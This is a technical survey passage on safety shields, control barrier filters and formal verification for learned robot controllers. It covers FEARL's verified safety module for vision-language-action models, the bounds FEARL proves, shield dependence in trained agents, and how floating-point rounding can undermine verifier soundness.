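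The backup's four crashes suggest that the simulated runs went beyond the conditions of the proof. The verified model assumes that the free space on either side of the car stays constant, which isn't true near an obstacle. The shielded car also braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified set, and the proof doesn't cover this braking. Five runs are too few to tell how much each part contributed to the success. As in a Simplex system, the shield still has to check every command from the normal controller.

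## Robots run by foundation models, with a small verified safety module

The Particle World networks have 448 weights each, and verifying one took up to 2.3 hours. A robot that follows written instructions and recognises what is in its camera images needs a far larger network. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "move to the red circle" and outputs the robot's movements. Corsi, Kim and Fox used a version of SmolVLA with a core of about 256 million parameters. Their system, FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), leaves such a model unverified and uses a second network, small enough to verify, to choose the action.

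### Why the whole model is too large

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the networks that current verifiers attempt. One benchmark consists of two vision transformers, a common type of image-processing network. They have only about 70,000 parameters each because the proposers used few layers to make verification feasible. SmolVLA's core is more than 3,000 times larger. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but its queries concern changes to the pixels of particular photographs. A safety proof for a robot would have to cover every image its camera could produce.

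Even with an unlimited verifier, someone would have to write down the input region P. For lidar, "obstacle ahead" is a short list of inequalities, but nobody knows how to list the combinations of pixel values that show one in a camera image. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, also treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach and proposes a Simplex design with a verified backup.

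### A large controller and a small safety module

FEARL has two parts, a large *controller* and a small *safety module*. The controller takes the image and the instruction and outputs a *context vector* of 12 to 128 numbers. The safety module takes this vector and the safety sensor readings and outputs the action. It has two layers of 32 units, or about 2,000 weights for a robot with 11 lidar readings and 16 context numbers. The controller's last step maps each context number to between −1 and 1, because the verifier can only search a bounded region.

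A safety rule forbids the module from choosing certain actions for certain sensor readings, whatever the context vector is. One rule for the indoor robot forbids driving forward when the three middle lidar beams read less than 0.2 metres. To check it, the verifier must cover all values of those three readings between 0 and 0.2, the other eight between 0 and 3, and every context number between −1 and 1. If the controller mistakes a chair for the goal and sends a context vector that effectively means "straight on", a module that meets the rule still doesn't drive into the chair.

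Engineers can therefore replace the controller without repeating the proof, as long as the module keeps its weights. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when a runtime check is independent of the controller in this way. The check must define a set of allowed actions that contains no unsafe ones. Testing each proposal with a small chance of error isn't enough, because a planner can keep submitting unsafe proposals until one is accepted. In their example, the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, so the chance of accepting at least one is 40% within 10 attempts and 92% within 50. FEARL's rules have the right form because the forbidden actions depend only on the sensor readings.

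However, FEARL's certificates are statistical because they come from ε-ProVe, the sampling method from the previous section. Corsi, Kim and Fox don't report a follow-up check with an exact verifier. The aim is for at most 0.5% of the certified volume to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence. But the controller may send only a tiny fraction of the possible context vectors. In one set-up, three of the twelve numbers encode the target, with one high and the other two low. Such vectors take up no volume in the space of possible vectors, so strictly speaking, a guarantee by volume doesn't cover them. Unsafe decisions usually extend to nearby inputs, where random tests can find them, but only an exact check could rule them out.

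In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a robot arm's policy in a similar place. They freeze the part that processes images and analyse only the small network behind it. Their analysis considers changes that a slightly shifted camera might cause and bounds, with a chosen probability, how much these can alter the arm's commands. It doesn't show that the commands are safe.

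### Certified volumes and test results

Corsi, Kim and Fox tested four set-ups in simulation. In Playground, a dot moves around a square arena, and the safety module reads the dot's position. Two set-ups use an indoor robot, a Hello Robot Stretch 2, which has 11 lidar beams and drives to a coloured goal. One uses a custom controller and the other uses SmolVLA. The fourth set-up uses an outdoor robot, the four-legged Unitree GO2, whose safety module reads its position and heading.

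| Set-up | Certified volume | Time to certify | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Interventions, share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
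| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

The shield ran only outside the certified region, and no violations occurred in any set-up that used it. The policies also solved most of their tasks without a shield, so a robot can learn through the small module. Corsi, Kim and Fox don't compare these policies with undivided ones trained on the same tasks, so it is unclear how the split affects performance.

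The certified volumes are hard to compare because they include states where no rule applies and any policy is safe. The outdoor rules only keep the robot from walking out of its workspace, and they apply in 25% of the domain. The 17.3% of the domain without a certificate could all lie in that part, which would leave 69% of it uncertified. In Playground, the rules apply in 36% of the arena, and at least 98% of that part has a certificate.

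The indoor robot has the opposite problem, because a state without a certificate isn't necessarily unsafe. If a rule applies only when all the beams it lists read below 0.2 metres, the five rules together concern about 1% of the lidar space. The module then can't break any rule in most of the 21.1% that lacks a certificate. The verifier probably didn't split the space finely enough to establish this. It could halve a box at most 20 times, which is less than twice per lidar beam, while narrowing a range of 3 metres to less than 0.2 takes four halvings.

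### Why a few interventions cost SmolVLA 12 points

With SmolVLA, the shield changed only 1.13% of the actions, but success fell by about 12 percentage points. A single intervention can make a run fail, and at this rate a full-length run of 500 steps contains between five and six, compared with 0.6 for the custom controller.

The shield also intervened in runs that would have succeeded without it. A collision ends the run, so the unshielded robot hit nothing in the 80.1% of runs in which it reached the goal. In every 100 runs, the shield turned roughly 12 successes into failures while preventing fewer than 3 collisions.

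One possible reason is that an intervention takes the robot into situations it didn't encounter in training. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this with a real robot arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The arm always hit it without a safety filter and never hit it with one, but with the filter the success rate of a VLA called π0.5 fell from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task. The success rate of another VLA, GR00T N1.5, fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task but rose slightly on the sponge task. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

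They then trained both models on the same number of demonstrations, but with more varied movements. With the filter on, success rose to between 65% and 90%. The filter was still necessary after this training. When they removed it in the sponge task, the retrained π0.5 avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and in 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

An allowed action can also lead to a state from which the policy can no longer finish the task safely, although a different controller might. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call this a "safe dead end" in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. A shield that checks only the next action can't detect it. The paper's method ranks alternative actions partly by an estimate of whether the task can still succeed, but it doesn't guarantee safety. In six test settings, it reduced the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and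 success stayed within 2.5 points of the original policy's.

FEARL's indoor rules can leave the robot without a permitted action. Suppose it faces a flat wall 21 centimetres away. Every beam reads more than 20 centimetres, so the rules let the robot drive forward. After one step, the wall is just under 15 centimetres away, and two beams on each side of the centre read less than 20. One rule now forbids turning left, another forbids turning right, and both forbid driving forward. The robot has no other actions. A realizability check like the one in the previous section would have found this conflict. Corsi, Kim and Fox don't say what the shield does in such a state, so it is unclear whether the conflict caused any of the failed runs.

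The loss can be far larger than 12 points. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, describes AEGIS, a filter that adjusts a VLA's commands as little as possible to avoid collisions. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when AEGIS was combined with an already trained policy, success on a task with an onion fell from 84.7% to 2.7%. Without the filter, the policy could place the onion without causing any safety cost, but its path went through an area where the filter tends to intervene. Success also fell sharply in tests where the objects' exact positions were known, so perception errors can't fully explain the drop.

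Other filters reduce task success less. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) gave a filter an exact copy of the simulator in which to test the policy's next movements. If they broke a rule, the filter looked for an alternative. For π0.5 on a set of household tasks, the filter changed 4.9% of decisions. The share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94%, while success fell from 88% to 83%. The share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 points. For SmolVLA in FEARL, that share fell by 12 points. SmolVLA's collisions were already rare, so the shield could do little to improve safety.

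### What the three bounds allow

Corsi, Kim and Fox prove three bounds that connect the certified volume to what happens at runtime. Let U be the uncertified share of the domain, and let ρ be the largest permitted share of unsafe inputs in the certified region. The number d describes how unevenly the robot visits the domain. It is 1 if the robot spends equal time everywhere, and 10 if it visits some part ten times as often as that. The bounds are:

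- The share of steps with a violation is at most ρ · d · (1 − U).
- The share of steps in the uncertified region, where the shield is active, is at most d · U.
- The shield lowers the average return by at most T · d · U · R, where T is the number of steps and R is the highest possible return of a run.

The first bound holds with the confidence of the certificate, provided that the shield prevents every violation in the uncertified region.

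For the indoor robot with the custom controller, U is 0.211 and T is 500. Even in the best case, where d is 1, the third bound permits a loss of

> 500 · 0.211 · R = 105.5 R

The robot earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step and 0.2 for a collision. The best run therefore scores just under 1 and the worst about −5.2, so the loss can't exceed about 6. The bound is uninformative for this robot, and also for the other set-ups, where it allows losses of 3, 44 and 7 times R. Limiting the loss to a tenth of R over 500 steps would require an uncertified volume below 0.02%.

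The bound is this loose because its proof includes a possible loss of R for every step in the uncertified region. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The robot behaves identically with and without the shield until the first intervention, so the shield can lower the success rate by at most the share of runs in which it intervenes. Corsi, Kim and Fox don't report this share, but it would be a better indication of how much the shield lowers the success rate than the certified volume is.

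The first bound is also weak. With ρ at 0.5% and d at 1, it permits violations in 0.39% of steps, or about two in a run of 500. FEARL had no violations in these tests, and that result, rather than the bound, is the evidence for its safety there.

In practice, d is far above 1, because most combinations of lidar readings never occur. In a walled room of 2.5 by 1.8 metres, a robot in the centre can't measure any distance beyond 1.54 metres. The lidar space allows readings of up to 3 metres per beam, and combinations in which all 11 readings are at most 1.54 metres fill less than 0.1% of it. A robot that received only such readings would have a d of more than 1,000. It could operate entirely in the uncertified region, even if that region were only 0.1% of the volume.

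The test results show the same mismatch. SmolVLA had the largest certified volume of the three navigation set-ups but needed the most interventions. Outdoor navigation had a larger certified volume than indoor navigation with the custom controller, but six times the intervention rate. To predict how often the shield will run, designers have to record the states the robot visits and count how many are certified.

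### Eighteen runs on a physical robot

Corsi, Kim and Fox also tested a real Stretch robot in a room of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, with three goals marked on the floor. A language model controlled the robot without camera images, and a tracking system supplied the robot's position. They trained the policy in simulation and didn't retrain it for the real robot.

The robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs (61.1%) both with and without the shield. It collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8%) without the shield and in none with it. The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, far more often than in any of the simulations.

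If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall among the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time, so the shield very probably prevented collisions. But the runs are too few to estimate closely how often the shielded robot would still collide, because a robot that crashes in 15% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing 18 without a crash. The equal success rates are also weak evidence that the shield doesn't reduce task success. With 11 successes in 18 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be between 36% and 83%, so a 12-point drop like SmolVLA's could easily go unnoticed.

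The verifier certified 77.1% of the domain for this robot, but it tested each box with only 100 random inputs instead of 3,500. A box in which 0.5% of inputs are unsafe would pass this test 61% of the time. Although Corsi, Kim and Fox give a confidence of 97.6%, this certificate is much weaker than those for the simulated robots. Because the shield is off in the certified region, any unsafe decision that the sampling missed would reach the wheels uncorrected.

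In one run, the tracking system reported the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it kept avoiding obstacles. The shield uses only lidar data, so a position-tracking error can ruin the task without disabling collision protection. Such an error could also compromise the outdoor robot's safety, because its safety rules depend on knowing its position.

### What the safety sensors cannot express

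The safety module can follow only rules about quantities its sensors measure. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of a robot that shouldn't place a glass cup near the edge of a table. Lidar distances don't show what the robot is holding. The camera image does, but it reaches the module only through the context vector, and the proof has to hold for every context vector. The certificate therefore doesn't depend on the large model's perception, but it also can't use anything that model recognises.

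The lidar can also miss obstacles. When a beam returns no valid reading, which can happen with reflective surfaces, the robot's software records 3 metres, the same value it uses for open space. Wan and colleagues prove that no check can make up for this ambiguity. If two situations produce the same readings but call for different actions, a check that lets the robot drive on in open space with a probability of at least 95% must do the same in front of an obstacle the lidar has missed. Only a better sensor or a more cautious robot would help.

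Some systems use another language model to handle rules about meaning. RoboGuard, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* also describes, translates safety rules from ordinary language into temporal logic. A program can then check the formulas reliably, but no proof shows that the translation is correct.

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond alignment* that people can also trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions, and they call for several layers of protection that take context into account. A misleading instruction could send FEARL's robot to the wrong place, but it couldn't turn off the collision rules. Those rules don't cover harm the robot causes by carrying out the wrong task without hitting anything. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that safety for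 such robots has to mean more than meeting physical constraints.

Robot arms need much more detailed measurements than FEARL's robots. The rules in Bolla's experiments forbid pushing other objects by more than 5 millimetres, pressing too hard or tilting a carried object too far. The filter needs almost exact object positions to choose a safe movement. On one set of tasks, a typical position error of 3.2 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain. Learned models could often detect a dangerous situation, but they were barely better than chance at identifying which of the available movements was safe. Even with the exact simulator, the filter was too slow for a real robot, because it took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the planned movement was unsafe and the robot carries out each decision in a quarter of a second.

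## Policies trained with a shield and deployed without one

Some researchers run a shield only during training, hoping the policy learns to act safely, and then deploy the policy alone. Even a filter as slow as Bolla's can be used this way if the training is done in a simulator. Unlike training for a Lyapunov certificate, this method doesn't end with a proof about the finished network, so the case for leaving the shield off depends on tests.

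### Control barrier functions

Many of these shields use a *control barrier function*. An ordinary barrier function h certifies one controller, under which h never falls faster than αh. A control barrier function only requires that in every permitted state, at least one action meets this condition, so a filter can use it to correct any controller.

Suppose the action is a velocity v that the robot adopts at once. Let a be the gradient of h, the direction in which h rises fastest. The rate of change of h is then a · v, and the condition is a · v ≥ −αh. The filter passes v if it meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest velocity that does:

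> v′ = v + (−αh − a · v) · a / |a|²

If h is the distance to a wall, α is 1 per second and the robot is 2 metres away, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 m/s towards the wall to 2 m/s. It does not change sideways motion. The speed limit shrinks with the distance, so the robot can approach the wall but never reaches it.

### Filtering and penalties in CBF-RL

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use this filter in two ways during training. The filter corrects each proposed velocity before the simulator carries it out, and it determines an extra reward:

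> r = min(a · v + αh, 0) + exp(−|v − v′|²/σ²) − 1

The first term measures how far the proposal breaks the condition. The rest falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction gets larger. In the wall example, with σ at 0.5, the two parts are −1 and −0.98. The navigation experiment multiplies the sum by 100, so the policy would lose 198 points for this proposal even though the filter prevents the crash. A step at full speed straight towards the goal earns 20 points.

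The condition on h concerns continuous motion, but a simulator moves in short steps. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the resulting error. It applies to a point whose velocity the controller sets directly, and to any controller that meets the condition everywhere and keeps the point in a bounded region. After k steps of length Δt,

> h ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ · h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

where h₀ is the starting value and μ is the largest error from treating h as linear within a step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter.

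This theorem supports the use of the filter in the simulator. It would cover the deployed policy only if the network met the condition everywhere without the filter, and Yang and colleagues don't prove that. Even during training, the theorem matches the setup only loosely. It assumes a smooth h, but in the navigation task h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has a kink wherever two of them are equally close. A humanoid robot also can't change its velocity instantly.

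In the navigation task, a point robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues tested each policy in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

Removing the filter from the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty raised its failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. The policy trained with only the filter did worse without it than a policy trained with neither. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, since adding the filter gained only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The filter seemed to help more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. In that case, without a runtime filter, the policy trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the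 time, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with only the penalty.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a camera and walked around them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, so that the robot would learn not to catch its toe. It climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high and concrete stairs outdoors. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, on which a policy trained without the barrier function stumbled.

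The robot climbed the stairs without seeing them, relying on its sense of its own joints and movements. A runtime filter would have needed the distance to the next riser, which the robot doesn't measure. The simulator provides that distance, so the method has the advantage of training with information that no filter on the robot would have. But Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for the humanoid, so these runs show only that the policy can work.

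### Agents that depend on their shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, studied dependence with a two-player version of the game *Snake*. Before each crossing, the shield calculated how likely each corridor was to lead to a collision in the near future, and it blocked corridors whose risk was above a threshold. Two of the agents trained with *informed* shields, which also gave them −100 points for every blocked corridor, as much as for losing a game. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

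| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

All four agents performed about equally well when deployed with a shield, but the agent trained without a shield won the most games when none of them had one. Someone choosing an agent by its training rewards would have picked a different one, because every agent trained with a shield earned higher rewards.

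Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, removed the shield partway through training. Their agents learned in six grid worlds in which they couldn't observe the full state. After 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, Carr and colleagues either switched the shield off or faded it out, applying it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. An episode could contain at most one violation. The table gives averages over the six worlds:

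| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The first 1,000 episodes were safe, but after the shield was suddenly switched off, the agents broke the rules in nearly half of the remaining 4,000. Carr and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the shield. Fading the shield out gradually exposes the agent to occasional penalties for unsafe actions while the shield still blocks most of those actions, but it didn't eliminate violations. They see removing the shield as most relevant where it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical.

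A larger study comes from aerospace. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, ten for each combination of task, learning algorithm and shield. In the main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to dock slowly. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls with distance, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. These are results for one learning algorithm, PPO, and a shield that simulates a backup controller:

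| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents that balanced a pendulum did equally well with and without the shield. Even within one row of the table, whether an agent came to depend on the shield varied with the random seed. A designer therefore has to test each finished agent without the shield and can't infer from the training method whether the agent needs it.

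An agent can also depend on its shield for safety even if its success rate barely changes without it. Hamilton and colleagues tried another shield, which checks a formula for the safe set instead of simulating the backup. Agents trained with this shield but no penalty docked in 85% of two-dimensional runs when the shield was on and 83% when it was off. But with it off, they broke a safety limit in an average of 155 out of 230 steps. Agents trained with both the shield and the penalty docked in 89% of runs with the shield off and broke a limit about once per run.

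In this version of the docking task, PPO agents that learned from the shield's corrected actions instead of their own never docked, with or without the shield. The most reliable way to train an agent for use without a shield was to train it without one and penalize violations. Hamilton and colleagues recommend combining a shield with a penalty only when training itself has to be safe.

### Why the results differ

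Without a penalty, a filter gives the policy no incentive to make safe proposals. In the wall example, it turns proposals of 3, 5 and 50 m/s into the same 2 m/s. The robot moves the same way and earns the same reward each time, so training doesn't favor one proposal over another. This explains the poor results of the filter-only policy in CBF-RL and probably much of the dependence in the docking task.

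A penalty helps only if the agent can learn from it. In CBF-RL, the penalty grows with the size of the correction, so a slightly better proposal immediately receives a smaller penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) goes further, with a training loss that pulls the policy's actions directly towards the filtered ones. By contrast, the informed shield in *Snake* gave the same −100 penalty for a slightly risky corridor as for a nearly certain collision. Könighofer and colleagues also suggest that, because the penalty comes several moves before the possible crash, the danger is harder to learn than when a crash follows at once.

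Shielded agents also get less experience of danger. A *Snake* agent that the shield always keeps away from collisions never practises escaping from a tight spot, so a single mistake after the shield is removed can put it in an unfamiliar position. Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the switch-off, which may be why even the sudden switch-off led to half as many violations as training without a shield, the reverse of the *Snake* result. Hamilton and colleagues found that a shield that intervenes at the last moment leaves more room for exploration than a barrier-based filter, which starts correcting earlier. CBF-RL succeeded with a barrier-based filter, so the timing of the intervention can't be decisive by itself.

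All these agents trained in simulation, where crashes are harmless, so the obvious comparison is with unshielded training that penalizes violations. Compared with that, the filter in CBF-RL gained 0.8 points, or 4.1 with disturbances, and the best shielded *Snake* agent won 94 fewer games. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports worse control of a pendulum, a cartpole and a quadrotor after removing both the shield and its penalty, but removing them together doesn't show which one mattered.

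### Keeping the same filter after training

A designer can treat the filter as a permanent part of the robot's environment instead of trying to make the policy independent of it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not reduce performance. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. If a policy is optimal in the filtered environment and runs through the same filter after deployment, it gets as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety. The policy needs no penalty and no information about the filter. But the theorem covers only the policy and filter together, so the policy alone could still command the robot to drive into the wall at 50 m/s.

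Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, report that adding a filter only after training often makes a controller perform worse, and that controllers trained with the filter learn to account for it. They tested this in simulation and on a small real drone.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, make the same case for robots that compete. Two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with this filter and kept the filter on afterwards. The robot won about 77% of its simulated games.

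Wu and colleagues also added the filter to four kinds of policy that had trained without it. This raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7 points. In a version of the game with one attacker and one defender, however, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four by 10 to 22 points. They explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

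The theory in this study again assumes perfect filters, but the actual filter was a learned approximation, and the robot still broke a rule in 10% to 12% of games. In ten attacks against a human, the real robot scored seven times and broke a rule twice. *FAITH* (2026) uses a similar method and acknowledges that its theoretical result doesn't guarantee the deployed controller's safety, because that result also assumes a perfect filter. Wu and colleagues don't report how their policy performs without the filter, so their experiment supports using the same filter in training and deployment but doesn't measure how much the policy depends on it.

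### Filters that keep a robot from arriving

A permanent filter can also keep a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot at position (x, y) steers towards the origin with velocity (−x, −ky), where k is positive. Without obstacles, it always arrives. Now suppose there is a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at (3, 0), and a filter removes any motion into it. At (4, 0), directly behind the obstacle, the controller's velocity points straight into it, so the filter removes all of the motion and the robot stands still.

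If the robot touches the obstacle slightly to one side of (4, 0), it slides along the edge. Its motion in the x direction carries it around the obstacle, while the correction −ky pulls it back towards the line y = 0. If k is below 4, the robot gets around. If k is above 4, it slides back to (4, 0). Every run that starts close enough ends there, so in those runs the robot stays safe but never reaches its target.

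Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, analyse *undesired equilibria*, states in which the filtered system comes to rest away from its target. They show that these equilibria can attract nearby runs even when the safe set is convex. Filters can also make the system repeat the same loop forever (a limit cycle) or move away without bound.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by training the controller and filter together. The method simulates runs from many starting points and adjusts the controller's gains, the value of α and the way the filter measures closeness between actions. In simulations of a point robot with five obstacles, the original system had three resting points that attracted nearby runs. After training, some resting points remained,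 but none attracted nearby runs, and every sampled run reached the target. With a single round obstacle and a controller of this kind, at least one of these resting points is unavoidable, so the best possible outcome is an unstable one. The paper proves that the unfiltered controller stays stable throughout training, but not that the harmful resting points disappear.

A stability proof for a controller may not hold once someone adds a filter. It still applies to runs in which the filter never intervenes, but an intervention can lead to a resting point that the original system didn't have.

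### What verification after training would add

A verifier could also check the condition in CBF-RL's filter, with P as the permitted states and Q as the velocities for which a · v is less than −αh. If it returned UNSAT for all of P, the network itself would meet the condition, which is the assumption missing from the theorem. The bound would then apply without a filter, provided that h is smooth and the robot moves like the point in the model.

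The navigation policy failed in 7.3% of tests, so a verifier would very likely find counterexamples. Designers could train the policy further on them or keep the filter active in the regions around them, as Corsi and colleagues did with their robots. Penalties during training might enlarge the certified region. Carr and colleagues point out that an agent without a shield may be easier to verify, because the analysis doesn't have to include the shield.

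The humanoid would be much harder to verify. Its network sets target positions for 12 leg joints 50 times a second, but the safety condition concerns the velocity of the whole body or the distance between a foot and a stair the robot can't see. Checking the joint targets at each step can't establish that either condition holds. Verification would require modeling how the legs, their motors and their contact with the ground behave over time, and proving stability took hours even for the much simpler robot arm.

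## Proofs that do not hold on the running system

A correct proof can still fail to protect a real robot, because it covers a mathematical model of the controller and the physics, not the actual program and machine. Even if the physics model is accurate, the network on the robot can output different actions from the network in the proof, because processors round numbers.

### Exact outputs and computed outputs

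Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers. A processor stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, but not the whole number between them. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216.
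- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1, which is the exact answer.

If this sum were the score for "brake", and "hold speed" scored 0.5, a car would brake when the terms were added in one order and hold its speed when they were added in the other. The numbers in ordinary networks are much smaller, and so are the errors, but each unit may add up hundreds of terms. The definition of a network doesn't fix the order of addition. Software libraries use an order that suits the processor, and a graphics processor that splits a sum among many cores may change the order from one run to the next.

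Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A *theoretically sound* verifier bounds the network's exact output, while a *practically sound* one bounds every output that the deployed network might compute. Many verifiers round their own bounds outwards, but this makes them only theoretically sound.

In the example, a verifier that adds in the second order has nothing to round, so it reports an output of exactly 1, which is right for the exact network but wrong for a processor that adds in the first order. If the verifier follows the processor's order, it bounds the first sum between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 and the final result between 0 and 2, a range that includes both the exact output and the processor's.

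Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, the core of α,β-CROWN, and found that none was practically sound. They designed their test networks to expose the problem, so the result shows that such guarantees can fail but doesn't measure how often they fail for ordinary networks. Using more digits in the verifier wouldn't help, because it would only describe the network in exact arithmetic more precisely. A practically sound verifier would have to account for the processor's precision, rounding rules and order of operations. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to cover every possible order, and simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always produce the lowest result.

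### Putting the rounding into the proof

One response is to verify the network's code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict for 11% of the pieces and an incorrect one for 3%, so roughly a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

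The other response is to keep the proof about the exact network and add a bound on the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for networks that classify inputs. The property to certify is that no change to the input smaller than ε alters the chosen class. Let m be the lead of the winning class over a rival, and let L be a limit on how fast this lead can change with the input. For the exact network, m > Lε is enough. The new condition is

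> m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where m is now the lead that the processor computed, E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. With m = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, for instance, the certificate holds if the two error bounds add up to less than 0.4. A larger L could not replace them, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The underlying error bound holds for any order of additions, so the certifier doesn't need to know which order the processor uses.

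The cost is that fewer inputs receive a certificate. Murray measured this on six networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column shows the results when the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measures how far the two versions differ:

| Task | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, with rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
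| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network lost 27.2 percentage points, while a network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 on the 62-class task. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs. CIFAR-10 images have large numerical values compared with the changes the network has to withstand, so the rounding errors are large compared with the permitted change in the output. Certifying an input took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a calculation of up to about three minutes for each network. The method lost no certificates to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which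 many accelerators use to save time and energy.

The danger from 32-bit rounding seems small for ordinary networks. Murray took test images for which three networks had certificates in exact arithmetic and searched for nearby images that the 32-bit networks classified differently. The search found none at the distances the certificates normally cover, and found failures only for changes of about two millionths or less. But rounding did break certificates at normal distances in deliberately altered networks.

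A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The theory also leaves out some of the combined operations and special number formats that accelerators use. It covers only single decisions by a classifier, and a closed-loop proof for a controller would require much more.

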